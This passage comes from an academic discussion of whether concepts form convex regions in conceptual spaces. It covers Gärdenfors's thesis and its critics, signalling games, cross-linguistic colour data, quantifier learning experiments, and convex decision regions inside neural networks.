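Gärdenfors originally chose convexity partly because Shepard had suggested that evolution would not have produced oddly shaped regions. He supported the choice by arguing, on grounds of cognitive economy, that a person who remembers the prototypes does not need to remember the boundaries. For example, labelling 330 colour samples one by one takes 330 entries, whereas eleven prototypes in a three-dimensional space take 33 numbers and also cover shades outside the sample.

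Learning also takes little computation, because the learner can use the average of the examples seen so far as the prototype. If someone's first three lemons score 7, 8 and 9 for sourness, the prototype is at 8. A fourth lemon that scores 6 moves it to 7.5, and only the boundaries with neighbouring concepts shift.

Hernández-Conde agrees that this is efficient, but points out that the efficiency comes from using prototypes. Someone who uses city-block distance remembers the same 33 numbers but gets non-convex regions. To support convexity, one would need to show a benefit that non-convex regions lack.

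There is at least one argument for requiring concepts to be convex rather than just star-shaped. Suppose a learner knows three members of a concept, at the corners of a triangle. If the learner assumes that the concept is convex, everything inside the triangle also belongs to it. A learner who assumes only that the concept is star-shaped around a known centre can add just the three lines from the centre to the corners, which cover no area. Assuming convexity therefore lets people infer much more from the same examples, but the inferences are guaranteed to be correct only if the concept is convex. This is a good reason to prefer convex concepts where we are free to draw the boundary, as with colour words, but not to expect convexity where facts about the world fix it, as with POISONOUS.

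### A game of signals

The prototype argument takes the prototypes for granted. The linguist Gerhard Jäger found a way to do without them. Jäger, in *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability*, describes a game in which one player, the sender, sees a point m in a Euclidean space, such as a shade of colour, and sends one of a small number of signals. The other player, the receiver, then guesses a point, and both earn more the more similar the guess is to m. If S is the sender's rule for choosing signals and R the receiver's rule for interpreting them, the average payoff is

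u(S, R) = Σ π(m) · sim(m, R(S(m)))

where π(m) is the probability of m and the sum runs over all the points.

Once the receiver has a fixed guess for each signal, the sender does best to choose the signal whose guess is nearest to m. This divides the space into Voronoi cells. For each signal, the receiver does best to guess the point that is most similar on average to the shades for which the sender uses it. These guesses serve as prototypes, although the model doesn't assume any at the start.

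Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, work through a simple case with points spread evenly between 0 and 1, two words, and a loss equal to the squared distance between point and guess. If the receiver begins by taking the words to mean 0.1 and 0.5, the sender should switch words halfway between them, at 0.3. The receiver's best guesses are then the midpoints of the two intervals, 0.15 and 0.65, which moves the switch to 0.4. Repeating these steps moves it to 0.45 and on towards 0.5. When the switch is at 0.5, the best guesses are 0.25 and 0.75, and neither player can gain by changing.

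A pair of rules is a strict Nash equilibrium if each is the only best response to the other. In games with finitely many rules and separate roles for the players, these equilibria are exactly the evolutionarily stable states. In such a state, a few people who speak differently cannot get the rest to switch. The evolution is cultural, since people copy ways of speaking that work.

A stable language can be worse than another possible one. In a square with two words, the players can divide the space into left and right halves or along the diagonal, and both divisions are equilibria. If the sides have length 1, the average squared error is 0.104 for the halves and 0.111 for the diagonal division. Jäger and colleagues show that the diagonal language is unstable and gives way to the better one. They also show that in some oblong spaces evolution can settle on the worse of two divisions, though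 the cells are convex in all of these divisions.

Jäger also tried the game on a disc with four common colours near its edge, placing blue and green closest together and red and yellow next closest. With two signals, the only stable language groups red with yellow and green with blue. With three, a stable language can group either green with blue or red with yellow, giving each of the other two colours its own word. In a simulation of 20,000 generations, the population used the three-word language that groups green with blue for 18,847 generations. The pattern resembles the way real languages name colours, though Jäger picked most of the settings by hand.

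In *The evolution of convex categories*, Jäger (2007) concluded from results like these that convexity need not be a basic assumption, because communication produces it under very general conditions. Hernández-Conde replies that Jäger assumes Euclidean distance, and so assumes what Gärdenfors wanted to show. The objection is correct about the shape of the regions. The regions in the sender's first best response are already convex, before any evolution, because Voronoi cells are always convex under Euclidean distance. With city-block distance, the same game would produce non-convex regions. The game does still explain where prototypes could come from.

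### Convexity and efficient communication

In 2024 Gärdenfors suggested that convexity and his other criteria help make communication efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, proved that neither convexity nor efficiency implies the other. They call a vocabulary efficient if no other vocabulary of the same complexity would give listeners more information about what the speaker has in mind.

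Any convex vocabulary would be useless in some circumstances. For example, if people only ever needed to tell one red from another, a language with a single word for red would convey nothing. Imel and Zaslavsky also generated 971,525 convex colour vocabularies, choosing prototypes to make them uninformative, and many were highly inefficient. None of this contradicts Gärdenfors, who never claimed that convexity was sufficient.

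An efficient vocabulary with non-convex concepts would be more damaging to the convexity criterion. One proposed example is a pair of words for directions, one meaning "straight" (forward or back) and the other "turn" (left or right). Neither concept is convex on the circle of directions, yet the pair can be optimal. However, the example treats opposite directions as perfectly similar. Distance in a conceptual space represents dissimilarity, so forward and back would be the same point, and STRAIGHT would be one unbroken stretch. The example therefore shows only that efficient concepts can be non-convex in a space that does not match the speakers' own sense of similarity.

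Colour is a better test, because its space does reflect perceived similarity. The most efficient colour vocabularies are mostly convex. Imel and Zaslavsky shifted each of the colour vocabularies of 110 languages around the hue dimension in 39 steps. They found that 93 per cent of the real vocabularies were more efficient than all their shifted versions, but only 13 per cent were more convex than all of them. So convexity cannot explain why languages have the colour words they do, and it may be largely a by-product of efficiency.

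### A meeting of minds

Jäger's two players share one space, whereas real people may have different ones. *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds* (Warglien and Gärdenfors, 2011) examines how people with different spaces can still come to understand each other. Its simplest case is a child pointing at a toy and watching where an adult looks. The two keep adjusting until the adult looks at the toy and each can see that the other is looking at it.

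More formally, a pair of points (x₁, x₂) represents what each person has in mind, and an exchange of words turns it into a new pair (y₁, y₂). The two people have reached an understanding when the exchange leaves the pair unchanged, which makes the pair a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point if the space of pairs is convex and compact (bounded and including its own edges) and the exchange is continuous, so that small differences in what people have in mind make only small differences to the outcome.

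The theorem is easy to see on a line from 0 to 1. The graph of a continuous function from the line to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, which is a fixed point. A function that sends everything below 0.5 to 1 and everything else to 0 has no fixed point, because it jumps across the diagonal.

Words look more like the second function, since their number is limited and the choice of word changes abruptly at a boundary. Warglien and Gärdenfors answer that words can approximate a continuous function. Joining each prototype to its neighbours gives a mesh of triangles, and if the mesh is fine enough, we can specify where the function maps the corners and interpolate the rest.

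A fixed point does not require convexity, however. A solid plus sign can be stretched into a disc without tearing, so every continuous function from the plus sign to itself also has a fixed point. The guarantee fails for shapes such as a ring, because rotating a ring by ten degrees moves every point. Warglien and Gärdenfors concede in a footnote that convexity is not necessary, and describe their argument as an inference to the best explanation.

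A larger difficulty is that the theorem concerns the shape of the whole space. A disc of colours is convex however a language divides it up. To learn anything about RED, we would have to apply the theorem to that region alone, which means assuming that a conversation about red things never leaves it. A fixed point also doesn't ensure much understanding. If every exchange rotated all the colours ten degrees around the disc, only the grey at the centre would stay fixed, so people would agree only about grey.

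### What would refute the thesis

Hernández-Conde concludes that convexity is not mandatory, and Gärdenfors agrees. But Gärdenfors complains that most of the objections show only that the thesis could be false, which is true of any empirical law. Evidence about colours, for instance, cannot guarantee that abstract concepts are convex, but he offers that as a hypothesis to test. He sees no genuine counterexample in Hernández-Conde's paper, and their exchanges about apples and swans show that one might be hard to find.

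Hernández-Conde objects that an apple has a dent at the top, so its shape is not convex. Gärdenfors replies that this confuses an apple with the concept of an apple. He claims that any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape. He illustrates this with the curve that Hernández-Conde uses for an apple's outline, in which only a radius r varies. If two values of r give apples, so do the values between them. But changing r only makes the curve larger or smaller, so the example is about the size of apples, not their shape. Gärdenfors admits that his prediction about shapes cannot be tested directly until someone specifies the dimensions of shape.

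Swans are black or white, and Hernández-Conde infers that the colour region of SWAN is in two pieces. According to Gärdenfors, colour does not determine what counts as a swan. People would call a yellow bird a swan if it resembled one in every other respect, just as European explorers accepted Australia's black swans as swans. This is plausible, and one could test it by showing people pictures of grey or yellow swans. But if theorists may declare a domain irrelevant whenever they find a gap in it, no gap can count against the convexity thesis.

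Researchers are similarly free to choose how to measure distance. In a December 2024 paper, Gärdenfors uses Euclidean or city-block distance for many kinds of word, and polar coordinates (an angle and a distance from a centre) for colour words and prepositions. A curved band of medium saturation that runs a third of the way round the colour disc is convex in polar coordinates, but not under Euclidean distance, because a straight line between its ends leaves the band.

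Kinship terms may be a real counterexample. Imel and Zaslavsky point out that Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, has terms that grandparents and grandchildren use for each other. On a dimension of generations, such a term covers +2 and −2 but not the parents, siblings and children in between. A defender of convexity could instead measure the number of generations between two relatives regardless of direction, which puts both grandparents and grandchildren at 2 and makes the category convex. That choice would be ad hoc without independent support, for example from how Northern Paiute speakers judge the similarity of relatives.

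For a fair test, researchers would therefore have to choose the domains, dimensions and distance measure before looking at the categories. MOUNTAIN would be a good candidate. Gärdenfors says that its region on axes of width and height is roughly triangular, because a very high formation is a mountain whatever its width, while a lower and very wide one may not be. Hernández-Conde observes that the sloping side might curve inwards, making the region non-convex, and that nobody has given a reason why it should not. Researchers could test this by showing people hills of many widths and heights. If most people called two of them mountains but consistently said that one directly between them in width and height was not, the thesis would be false for that concept.

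### Correlations between domains

Whether a triangle is convex also depends on how we measure distance. If width and height are separable dimensions, city-block distance applies, and a triangle is not convex because only boxes are convex under that distance. Bechberger and Kühnberger consider this a general problem with the convexity criterion and give the age and height of children as an example.

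The box for CHILD includes impossibly tall infants because they count as lying between real children. If a newborn of 50 centimetres and a twelve-year-old of 150 centimetres are members, a convex region must also contain the other two corners of their box, which are a newborn of 150 centimetres and a twelve-year-old of 50 centimetres.

The same thing happens whenever distances add up across domains. A convex region then contains every combination of the values that occur in each domain. If APPLE includes a sour green apple and a sweet red one, it must also include a sweet green one and a sour red one. The shape of the region therefore cannot show that redder apples tend to be sweeter.

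With Euclidean distance, CHILD could be a slanted ellipse, which is convex. Bechberger and Kühnberger reject this solution because city-block distance fits people's similarity judgements better when stimuli differ in several domains. Euclidean distance would also leave little reason to divide a space into domains, since domains mainly affect how distances combine.

They give up convexity instead, and build each concept from several boxes that share a central area. CHILD might consist of one box for ages 0 to 7 and heights from 50 to 125 centimetres, and another for ages 5 to 13 and heights from 105 to 165. The overlap, from 5 to 7 years and 105 to 125 centimetres, serves as the prototype. The combined region is star-shaped and excludes both a one-year-old of 150 centimetres and a twelve-year-old of 60. It still includes a newborn of 125 centimetres, but using more boxes, each smaller, would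 improve the fit. Membership decreases exponentially with distance from the boxes, so the concept has no sharp edge.

Allowing star-shaped regions causes a problem when people combine concepts. The overlap of two star-shaped regions may not be star-shaped, and may even fall into separate pieces, whereas the overlap of two convex regions is always convex. Bechberger and Kühnberger repair the overlap by stretching the pieces until they meet at a common point, but this brings in things that do not fall under both concepts. Hernández-Conde does not want to require star-shaped regions either. If the colours of swans form two separate regions, the result is neither star-shaped nor convex.

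Gärdenfors's definition lists the correlations separately from the regions, and *Conceptual Coherence* (Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors, 2024) describes the correlations with the principal components used in its measure of coherence. Each domain can then keep its convex region. This saves the 2014 version of the criterion, which applies to each domain separately, but not the 2004 version, which applies to the whole space.

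## Evidence from colour words, quantifiers and learning experiments

Colour gives the convexity criterion its fairest test, because researchers had mapped the space of colours before anyone asked what shapes colour words pick out in it. Most of the data come from the World Color Survey, which the linguist Paul Kay and co-workers launched in 1976. Critics had attacked the methods of an earlier study by Kay and the anthropologist Brent Berlin, which covered speakers of 20 languages who all lived around San Francisco Bay. For the new survey, fieldworkers interviewed speakers of 110 unwritten languages, an average of 24 per language according to Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey*. Each speaker named 330 colour chips, shown one at a time in random order. The chips cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from white to black.

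### Cutting up the colour solid

Jäger used these answers to test Gärdenfors's thesis in *Natural color categories are convex sets* (2009). He cleaned the data first because one person's answers are noisy. For example, a speaker may call two similar chips red and the chip between them brown because of a moment's inattention. He described the cleaning steps in *The semantics of color terms* (2010).

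For each colour word, Jäger counted how many speakers had used it for each chip, producing a list of 330 numbers per word. He then used principal component analysis to find 15 patterns that account for 91.6 per cent of the variation among these lists. He rebuilt each speaker's categories as mixtures of these patterns, treated the remaining variation as noise, and assigned each chip to the word that scored highest for it.

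If two convex regions do not overlap, a flat surface can separate them. Jäger therefore used a program to find the flat cut through CIELAB that best separated each pair of a speaker's categories. For six colour words, there are 15 pairs and so 15 cuts. Each word is involved in five of these cuts, and the points on its side of all five form a convex region, because any overlap of half-spaces is convex. On average, these regions gave the right word for 93.7 per cent of the 330 chips.

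The smoothing did not use the chips' positions in CIELAB, so it could not have built in convexity directly. But it pulled every speaker's categories towards patterns common across the survey, and a word that covered two separate patches in one language might have lost one of them. The figure of 93.7 per cent is for the smoothed categories, and the raw answers probably fit less well. Jäger reports that keeping a different number of patterns changed the result little. Imel and Zaslavsky instead smoothed the data by giving each chip its most common name in each language, and they also found the vocabularies highly convex.

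Their measure is more lenient than Jäger's. It compares a category with its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it. If a word covers 45 chips and its hull contains 50, the word scores 45/50, or 0.9. Apart from the greys, the chips all lie on the surface of the colour solid. On a perfect sphere, no surface point lies between other surface points, so even a random set of chips would score 1. The colour solid is too irregular for that, but its shape may help explain why shifting the vocabularies around the hue dimension left them almost as convex as before. Jäger's test is harder to pass because it requires a flat surface to separate categories, and no flat surface separates two randomly scattered sets of chips.

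Both tests depend on straight lines in CIELAB, which only approximates how people judge similarity. A category that fails in CIELAB might pass in the polar coordinates that Gärdenfors now prefers for colour words, or the reverse. Straight lines between vivid chips also pass through the dull colours inside the solid, and the surface chips provide little evidence about how people name those.

The optimal-partition studies score divisions of the colour chips by similarity, without using straight lines. Regier and colleagues (2007) used a formula for well-formedness that rewards similarity within categories and dissimilarity between them. They had a computer search for the highest-scoring divisions into three, four, five and six categories, and each result resembled the vocabulary of some real language. Most real vocabularies also scored higher than copies of themselves shifted around the hue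 dimension. Imel and Zaslavsky report that Douven and Gärdenfors later found the best-formed divisions to be convex. Colour words could therefore be convex because they group similar shades together, without any separate preference for convexity. These studies still measure similarity in CIELAB, so doubts about that space apply to them too.

In *Colors, features and power laws*, Jäger says only that colour words are convex to a good approximation. He is more critical of the detailed rules that Kay and others proposed for which colours can share a word. Those rules exclude a vocabulary with one word for white and yellow, one for green and blue, and separate words for red and black, but 61 speakers in the survey use it. A word for both white and yellow can still be convex, because yellow is the lightest of the vivid colours and so lies near white. Jäger found that vocabularies range smoothly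 from common to rare, with no sharp line between possible and impossible ones.

### Words for quantities

Linguists have extended the convexity criterion to quantifiers, expressions such as "some", "most" and "at least 3". For quantifiers, betweenness is defined on sets. A set B lies between A and C if it contains everything in A and is contained in C. A quantifier is convex if, whenever it holds of A and C, it also holds of every set between them. "Between 3 and 6" is convex. If three squares are red and more are painted red until there are six, "between 3 and 6 of the squares are red" remains true at every step. "An even number" is not convex, because "an even number of the squares are red" is true with two red squares and with four, but false with three.

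Chemla, Buccola and Dautriche (2019), in *Connecting content and logical words*, relate convexity, which they call connectedness, to monotonicity, a stricter property that linguists had studied for decades. An upward monotone quantifier stays true as the set grows, like "at least 3", and a downward monotone one stays true as it shrinks, like "at most 2". They prove that a quantifier is monotone exactly when it and its negation are both convex. For words that depend only on a count, one can see why by painting squares red one at a time. A convex quantifier can't go from true to false and back to true. If its negation is convex too, it can't go from false to true and back to false, so it changes at most once and is therefore monotone. "Between 3 and 6" is convex but changes twice, and its negation, "fewer than 3 or more than 6", isn't convex because it has a gap from 3 to 6.

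In 1981 Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that every simple determiner in any language expresses either a monotone quantifier or several monotone quantifiers joined by "and". All such meanings are convex. For instance, "between 3 and 6" means "at least 3 and at most 6". English has no single word with this kind of meaning, apart from number words if "five" means exactly five. Polish may have one in *kilka*, which dictionaries usually define as between three and nine. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, add that nobody seems to have tested whether the upper limit is part of the word's meaning or listeners only infer it.

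In a check they describe as preliminary, Chemla and colleagues looked through the expressions in a questionnaire that linguists had used to survey quantifiers across languages. The only non-convex one they found was "either very few or else very many students", which contains an explicit "or". "An even number of" is harder to reconcile with the thesis because it is a short, ordinary phrase. They point out that its gaps come from the adjective "even", but that makes the adjective an exception instead.

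### Learning a rule by trial and error

If languages favour convex meanings, people may find such meanings easier to learn. Chemla and colleagues tested this with 63 adults, each of whom had to discover one hidden rule about the number of red circles in a row of five. Participants said whether each display fitted the rule and then learned whether they were right. They continued until they got all six displays in a block right or had seen 250 displays.

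Monotone rules such as "3, 4 or 5 red circles" took an average of 28 displays to learn. Rules that were convex but not monotone, such as "2, 3 or 4", took 58, and non-convex rules took 91. With only nine people per rule, the overall effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The non-convex rules also varied widely. "0, 1 or 5" took 67 displays and "0, 4 or 5" took 61, only slightly more than the average for convex rules that were not monotone, whereas "1, 2 or 4" took 144.

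The two easier non-convex rules are the negations of convex ones. Someone who knows when "2, 3 or 4" applies can learn "0, 1 or 5" by swapping the yes and no buttons. The negation of "1, 2 or 4" is "0, 3 or 5", which also has gaps. When Chemla and colleagues reanalysed the data by whether the rule, its negation, both or neither was convex, convexity had a clear effect (p < 0.001), though they thought of this analysis after seeing the results.

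Their most direct evidence comes from the guesses people made while learning. Participants who had said yes to both neighbouring numbers within a block, for example to two and four red circles, said yes to the number between them 68 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 54 per cent if they had said yes to only one neighbour and 40 per cent if to neither. The difference remained after controlling for the type of rule, so people tended to fill gaps whether or not the rule itself contained gaps.

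Adults might do this because they already speak a language full of convex words. In a follow-up study that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik summarise, baboons, which have no such language, learned monotone and convex rules equally well, and both more easily than non-convex ones. A preference for rules without gaps can therefore exist without language. The extra advantage of monotone rules appeared only in humans, so it could come from language, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

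### The meaning of "gleeb"

Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026), in *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*, ran a larger experiment and found a weaker effect of convexity. They taught 372 English speakers the invented word "gleeb" in sentences such as "Gleeb of the squares are red". Each person learned one of eight meanings, such as "at least 3" or "an even number", with 44 to 50 people per meaning. They saw 84 displays with feedback, then 12 test displays without it. Four of the meanings are relevant to convexity. The last column gives the share of people who answered at least 10 of the 12 test displays correctly.

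| Meaning of "gleeb" | Monotone | Convex | Correct answers in test | People who learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | yes | yes | 81% | 51% |
| At most 2 | yes | yes | 67% | 30% |
| Between 3 and 6 | no | yes | 67% | 22% |
| An even number | no | no | 58% | 22% |

"At least 3" was clearly the easiest. The test of convexity is the comparison of "between 3 and 6" with "an even number", and the difference between those two could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.36).

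Ramotowska and colleagues then grouped people by what they had typed when asked what "gleeb" meant. Some gave the correct quantifier, some gave a wrong one such as "most", and the rest gave none, which suggests that any learning in this last group was implicit. When the analysis controlled for group, people did better on "between 3 and 6" than on "an even number" (p = 0.01).

That result deserves some caution because the analysis was exploratory and held constant whether people could state a word's meaning. Being able to do so is partly a result of having learned the word, so holding it constant can distort a comparison of how well people learned. The two meanings also differ in a simpler way, since zero is an even number but is not between 3 and 6. People learning "an even number" or "at most 2", which both include zero, got only half of the displays with no target objects right, against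 87 per cent for the other two meanings. If one test display in twelve had no target objects, this would account for about 3 of the 9 percentage points separating "an even number" from "between 3 and 6".

Familiarity may work in the other direction, since every adult participant already had the concept of an even number. In an earlier experiment, Ramotowska's non-convex meaning was "at most 2 or at least 7", which slowed learners down more. Ramotowska and colleagues suspect that this meaning was difficult partly because people rarely express it.

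### Simulated learners

Researchers can train artificial neural networks on far more examples than a person would sit through, and the networks start without any language. In a 2020 experiment, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik generated many artificial colour vocabularies, each with seven words, and trained small networks to name points in CIELAB. After a fixed amount of training, they tested the networks on new colours. The more convex the vocabulary, by the convex-hull measure, the more often the networks chose the right word. Convexity predicted accuracy better than other simple geometric properties did, and it still mattered after they controlled for whether planes could separate the categories.

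The networks received each colour as a set of CIELAB coordinates, so similar shades were similar inputs from the start. The experiment shows that convex categories are easier to learn in a given space, but not why a learner should have that space. A network that received hue in the coordinates of the grue space would presumably learn GRUE as easily as these networks would learn GREEN.

The best-known simulation of quantifier learning does not test convexity. In *Learnability and semantic universals* (2019), Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found that networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". The second meaning is the negation of "between 3 and 5", which is convex. As Ramotowska and colleagues point out, the networks did not distinguish a convex rule from its non-convex negation, so the result concerns monotonicity. A later study used a much wider range of quantifiers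 and a graded measure of monotonicity, and found that less monotone quantifiers were harder to learn. Convex quantifiers such as "between 3 and 6" were harder to learn than monotone ones but easier than those that were even less monotone.

Nina Gierasimczuk and colleagues (2023) simulated populations of speakers who had to communicate about quantities. Monotone and convex expressions both emerged, but convex ones tended to dominate. This differs from the learning experiments, in which monotone meanings did best. The reason may be that a word that limits the number from both sides is better for conveying roughly how many things there are, even if it is harder to learn.

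### Learning or communication

There are two main explanations of why vocabularies are mostly convex. According to the ease-of-learning hypothesis, languages keep the meanings that people learn quickly. It predicts that learners with no language and nobody to talk to will still favour convex meanings, as the baboons and the networks did.

An explanation based on learning also has to show how a preference in individual learners comes to shape a whole language. Fausto Carcassi and colleagues (2021) simulated this with 300 generations of ten neural networks. Each network learned a quantifier from a limited sample of an older network's answers, so copying errors accumulated over the generations. The first generation had random quantifiers, which are almost never monotone, but in many runs the last generation's quantifiers were almost fully monotone. Since every monotone quantifier is convex,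 a modest bias in learning can in principle lead a language to have mostly convex words.

The alternative, efficient communication, is that languages balance simplicity against informativeness. Convexity then depends on what people need to tell each other, and a non-convex word could survive if it were useful enough. Suppose two communities see the same colours, but one trades in yellow cloth. Efficient communication predicts that the traders will divide yellow more finely. A preference for easily learned words gives no reason to expect this difference.

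Convexity alone does little to distinguish real colour vocabularies from their shifted copies, but ease of learning could still distinguish them, because it may depend on other features too. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2025 study in which Douven compared only convex colour vocabularies and identified other features of natural ones that affect how well networks learn them.

Researchers also disagree about how closely efficiency and convexity are related. A thesis by Skinner introduced a measure of convexity for colour words with fuzzy boundaries, and concluded that convexity is an essential feature of efficient colour vocabularies. "Essential" seems too strong, since Imel and Zaslavsky found that even some of the theoretically optimal colour vocabularies are slightly non-convex. They also criticise another study that linked the two properties, because its sample left out vocabularies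 that are convex but far from efficient.

Perhaps the meanings that languages favour are just simpler to represent. In a study of tens of thousands of computer-generated quantifiers, the monotone ones had shorter logical formulas on average. At least for monotonicity, though, ease of learning by neural networks was a better predictor than simplicity. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because simpler meanings are usually also easier to learn.

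### Nouns

Nouns are harder to test than colours or numbers, because nobody has settled what "between" means for most objects. Chemla and colleagues ask whether a chair is between a sofa and a stool, and whether an eagle is between a plane and a cat. They accept that the convexity thesis has many exceptions among nouns and adjectives, and treat convexity as a strong tendency.

In 2016, Douven tested container words by using multidimensional scaling to build a space for a set of artificial containers. The containers that people judged typical of each word formed mostly convex regions. However, the thesis is easiest to satisfy for typical members, since the doubtful cases lie near a category's edges. The containers were also artificial shapes, so the study provides little evidence about nouns like APPLE, which draw on several domains.

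Experiments on learning nouns also suggest that people expect convexity. If someone hears a new word for a husky, a labrador and a chihuahua, they will apply it to a beagle. If the examples are a dog and a tree, they assume that two words happen to sound alike, as with the "bat" that flies and the "bat" that hits a ball, rather than that one word covers living things in general. Isabelle Dautriche and Chemla found this in adults, and a related study found a similar preference in children.

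A defender of convexity could use the same idea to explain away any counterexample, by counting a word with a gap in its meaning as two words. Ordinary tests for ambiguity limit when a word can be split this way. "Ann and Bob each bought a bat" sounds like a joke if one of them bought an animal and the other a piece of sports equipment. "Ann and Bob each saw a swan" is fine even if one swan was black and the other white, so "swan" counts as one word whether or not its region is convex.

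### Disjunctive and functional categories

People easily learn and use some concepts that have an "or" in their definition. A baseball pitch counts as a strike in several cases, including when the batter swings and misses, or when the batter doesn't swing and the pitch crosses the strike zone. Pitches can be placed on two dimensions, their distance from the zone and whether the batter swings. A wide pitch with a missed swing is a strike, and so is a pitch through the zone with no swing. If the dimensions are separable, the box between these two cases also contains a wide pitch with no swing, which is a ball. STRIKE is therefore not convex on these dimensions, though players learn it as children.

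Functional categories cause a similar difficulty. Dining chairs and beanbags are both seats, but an object shaped halfway between them might collapse under a sitter. Adding a dimension for how well an object supports a sitting person can restore convexity. This is reasonable for seats, because people judge objects by their uses. For STRIKE, the corresponding dimension would be whether the umpire counts the pitch against the batter, which restates the concept. As with kinship terms, the added dimension needs independent support.

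### Abstract and moral terms

Outside perception, the best-studied cases are grammatical words with only a few possible meanings. Modal words such as "must" and "may" vary in force (necessity or possibility) and in flavour (such as evidence or rules). "Must" expresses necessity in both flavours, as in "it must be raining" and "you must leave". Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues proposed in 2023 that force and flavour are always independent, so a modal must express every combination of its forces and flavours. For example, a modal that could mean both "necessary given the evidence" and "possible under the rules" would also have to mean "possible given the evidence" and "necessary under the rules". Imel and Zaslavsky regard this rule as equivalent to convexity.

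Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also include indefinite pronouns, such as "someone" and "anyone", among the words whose convexity efficient communication can explain. They caution that linguists may not yet have found the best way to lay out the possible meanings of these pronouns. The dimensions for quantifiers and indefinite pronouns come from linguistic theory, whereas those for colour come from people's judgements of similarity. A finding of convexity for quantifiers or pronouns therefore depends partly on whether linguists chose the right features.

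Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on moral terms, and simple examples give evidence both for and against convexity. If two people who have done the same work divide ten coins, most people would call a five-five split fair and would call it unfair for either person to take nine. On a scale of how many coins the first person gets, FAIR is an unbroken range in the middle and UNFAIR lies on both sides of it, so only FAIR is convex. UNFAIR also becomes convex if the scale measures distance from an equal split, but that scale is right only if people find the two unfair splits similar.

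Words for how people face danger fit the thesis better. Courage lies between too much fear and too little, and English has a separate word for each extreme. "Cowardly" and "reckless" each cover one unbroken stretch of that range.

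## What it means for a concept to be convex inside a neural network

To test the convexity criterion on people, researchers first have to reconstruct a space from similarity judgements. In a neural network, they can read the coordinates of every point directly, but they still have to decide what counts as lying between two points. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ways to decide this and a score for each. Both scores apply to decision regions. At a given layer, the decision region of CAT is the set of points that the network later classifies as cats.

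### Straight lines, curved surfaces and graphs

Euclidean convexity is the ordinary kind, which uses straight lines between activation vectors. But real inputs may reach only a small part of the space, such as a thin curved surface, and a straight line can leave that surface. For instance, a straight line from London to Sydney runs through the Earth. Geodesic convexity instead uses the shortest route along the surface, called a geodesic. A region is geodesically convex if at least one shortest route between any two of its points stays inside it. The definition says "at least one" because some pairs of points, such as the two poles, have many shortest routes between them. The northern hemisphere is geodesically convex, but the part of the Earth's surface north of 45° south is not, because the shortest route between two points at that latitude, 180° of longitude apart, crosses the South Pole.

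Nobody has a formula for the surface on which a network's activations lie, so Tětková and colleagues approximate it with a graph. They treat each activation vector in a sample as a node and link it to its nearest neighbours. A set of nodes is graph convex if, for any two nodes in the set, at least one shortest path between them stays within the set. As the sample grows, the shortest paths approach geodesics on the surface, provided the links become short enough and the data are not extremely dense or sparse anywhere.

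### Two scores

To find the Euclidean score of CAT at layer 6 of a 12-layer network, one runs a set of images through the network and keeps the layer-6 vectors of those the network classifies as cats. A program draws random pairs of these vectors, places ten evenly spaced points on the line between each pair, and feeds each point into layer 7 as if an image had produced it. The remaining layers then classify the point. If seven of the ten points are classified as cats, the pair scores 0.7. The score for CAT is the average over all sampled pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the number that Tětková and colleagues drew for medical images, this takes 50,000 runs for each class and layer.

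The graph score uses only actual activation vectors. Every vector at the layer, whatever its class, becomes a node, and the program links it to its ten nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, which is also the length of each link. The program then samples pairs of nodes from the same class and finds the shortest path between each pair with Dijkstra's algorithm. The pair's score is the share of nodes on the path, excluding the endpoints, that belong to that class. A directly linked pair scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.

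Suppose A and B are cats with no direct link. Links join A to P (length 2), P to Q (2), Q to B (2), A to R (3) and R to B (4). Starting from A, the algorithm reaches P at distance 2, R at 3 and Q at 4. It first finds a route to B through R, of length 7, then replaces it with the route through P and Q, of length 6. If P is a cat and Q is a dog, one of the two interior nodes is in the class, so the pair scores ½. Whether R is a cat doesn't matter, because the route through R is longer. If the program drew only two other pairs, one with a direct link, which scores 1, and one with no path, which scores 0, CAT would score (½ + 1 + 0)/3 = ½.

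### Why the last layer is always convex

In the space that feeds the final readout, every decision region is convex, whatever the network has learned. The readout gives each class k a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

a_k(z) = w_k·z + b_k

Softmax keeps these scores in the same order, so a point z belongs to class k when a_k(z) is greater than a_j(z) for every other class j. Take two points x and y in the region of k, and a point m = tx + (1 − t)y between them. Then

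a_k(m) = t·a_k(x) + (1 − t)·a_k(y)

and the same holds for a_j. Since class k beats class j at both x and y, it also beats it at m, so m belongs to the region. If the scores for apple, pear and plum are 2, 1 and 0 at x, and 5, 1 and 4 at y, they are 3.5, 1 and 2 at the midpoint, and apple still wins.

This proof does not depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights or a readout trained on meaningless labels. A Euclidean score of 100 per cent at the last layer is therefore guaranteed, whatever the network has learned. The proof also applies to a language model, which scores each possible next word by a weighted sum of its final activations. In any such model, the points at which "cat" is the most likely next word form a convex region.

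The guarantee of convexity covers only the classes the readout chooses among. Suppose the last layer has a single coordinate z, and the scores are −z − 1 for cat, 0 for truck and z − 1 for dog. Cat scores highest when z is below −1, truck when z is between −1 and 1, and dog when z is above 1. Each of these regions is convex, but ANIMAL, which covers cats and dogs, is not, because the truck region lies between them. The convexity of ANIMAL at the last layer would therefore be a real finding if the readout distinguishes only particular kinds of animal and vehicle.

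Concepts are not guaranteed to be convex in earlier layers either. Tětková and colleagues suggest that some features of networks could favor convexity, such as the softmax functions inside transformers and the many units that respond only on one side of a flat boundary. But a network with enough layers can combine these pieces into a region of almost any shape, including one with several separate parts.

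### Exclusive-or

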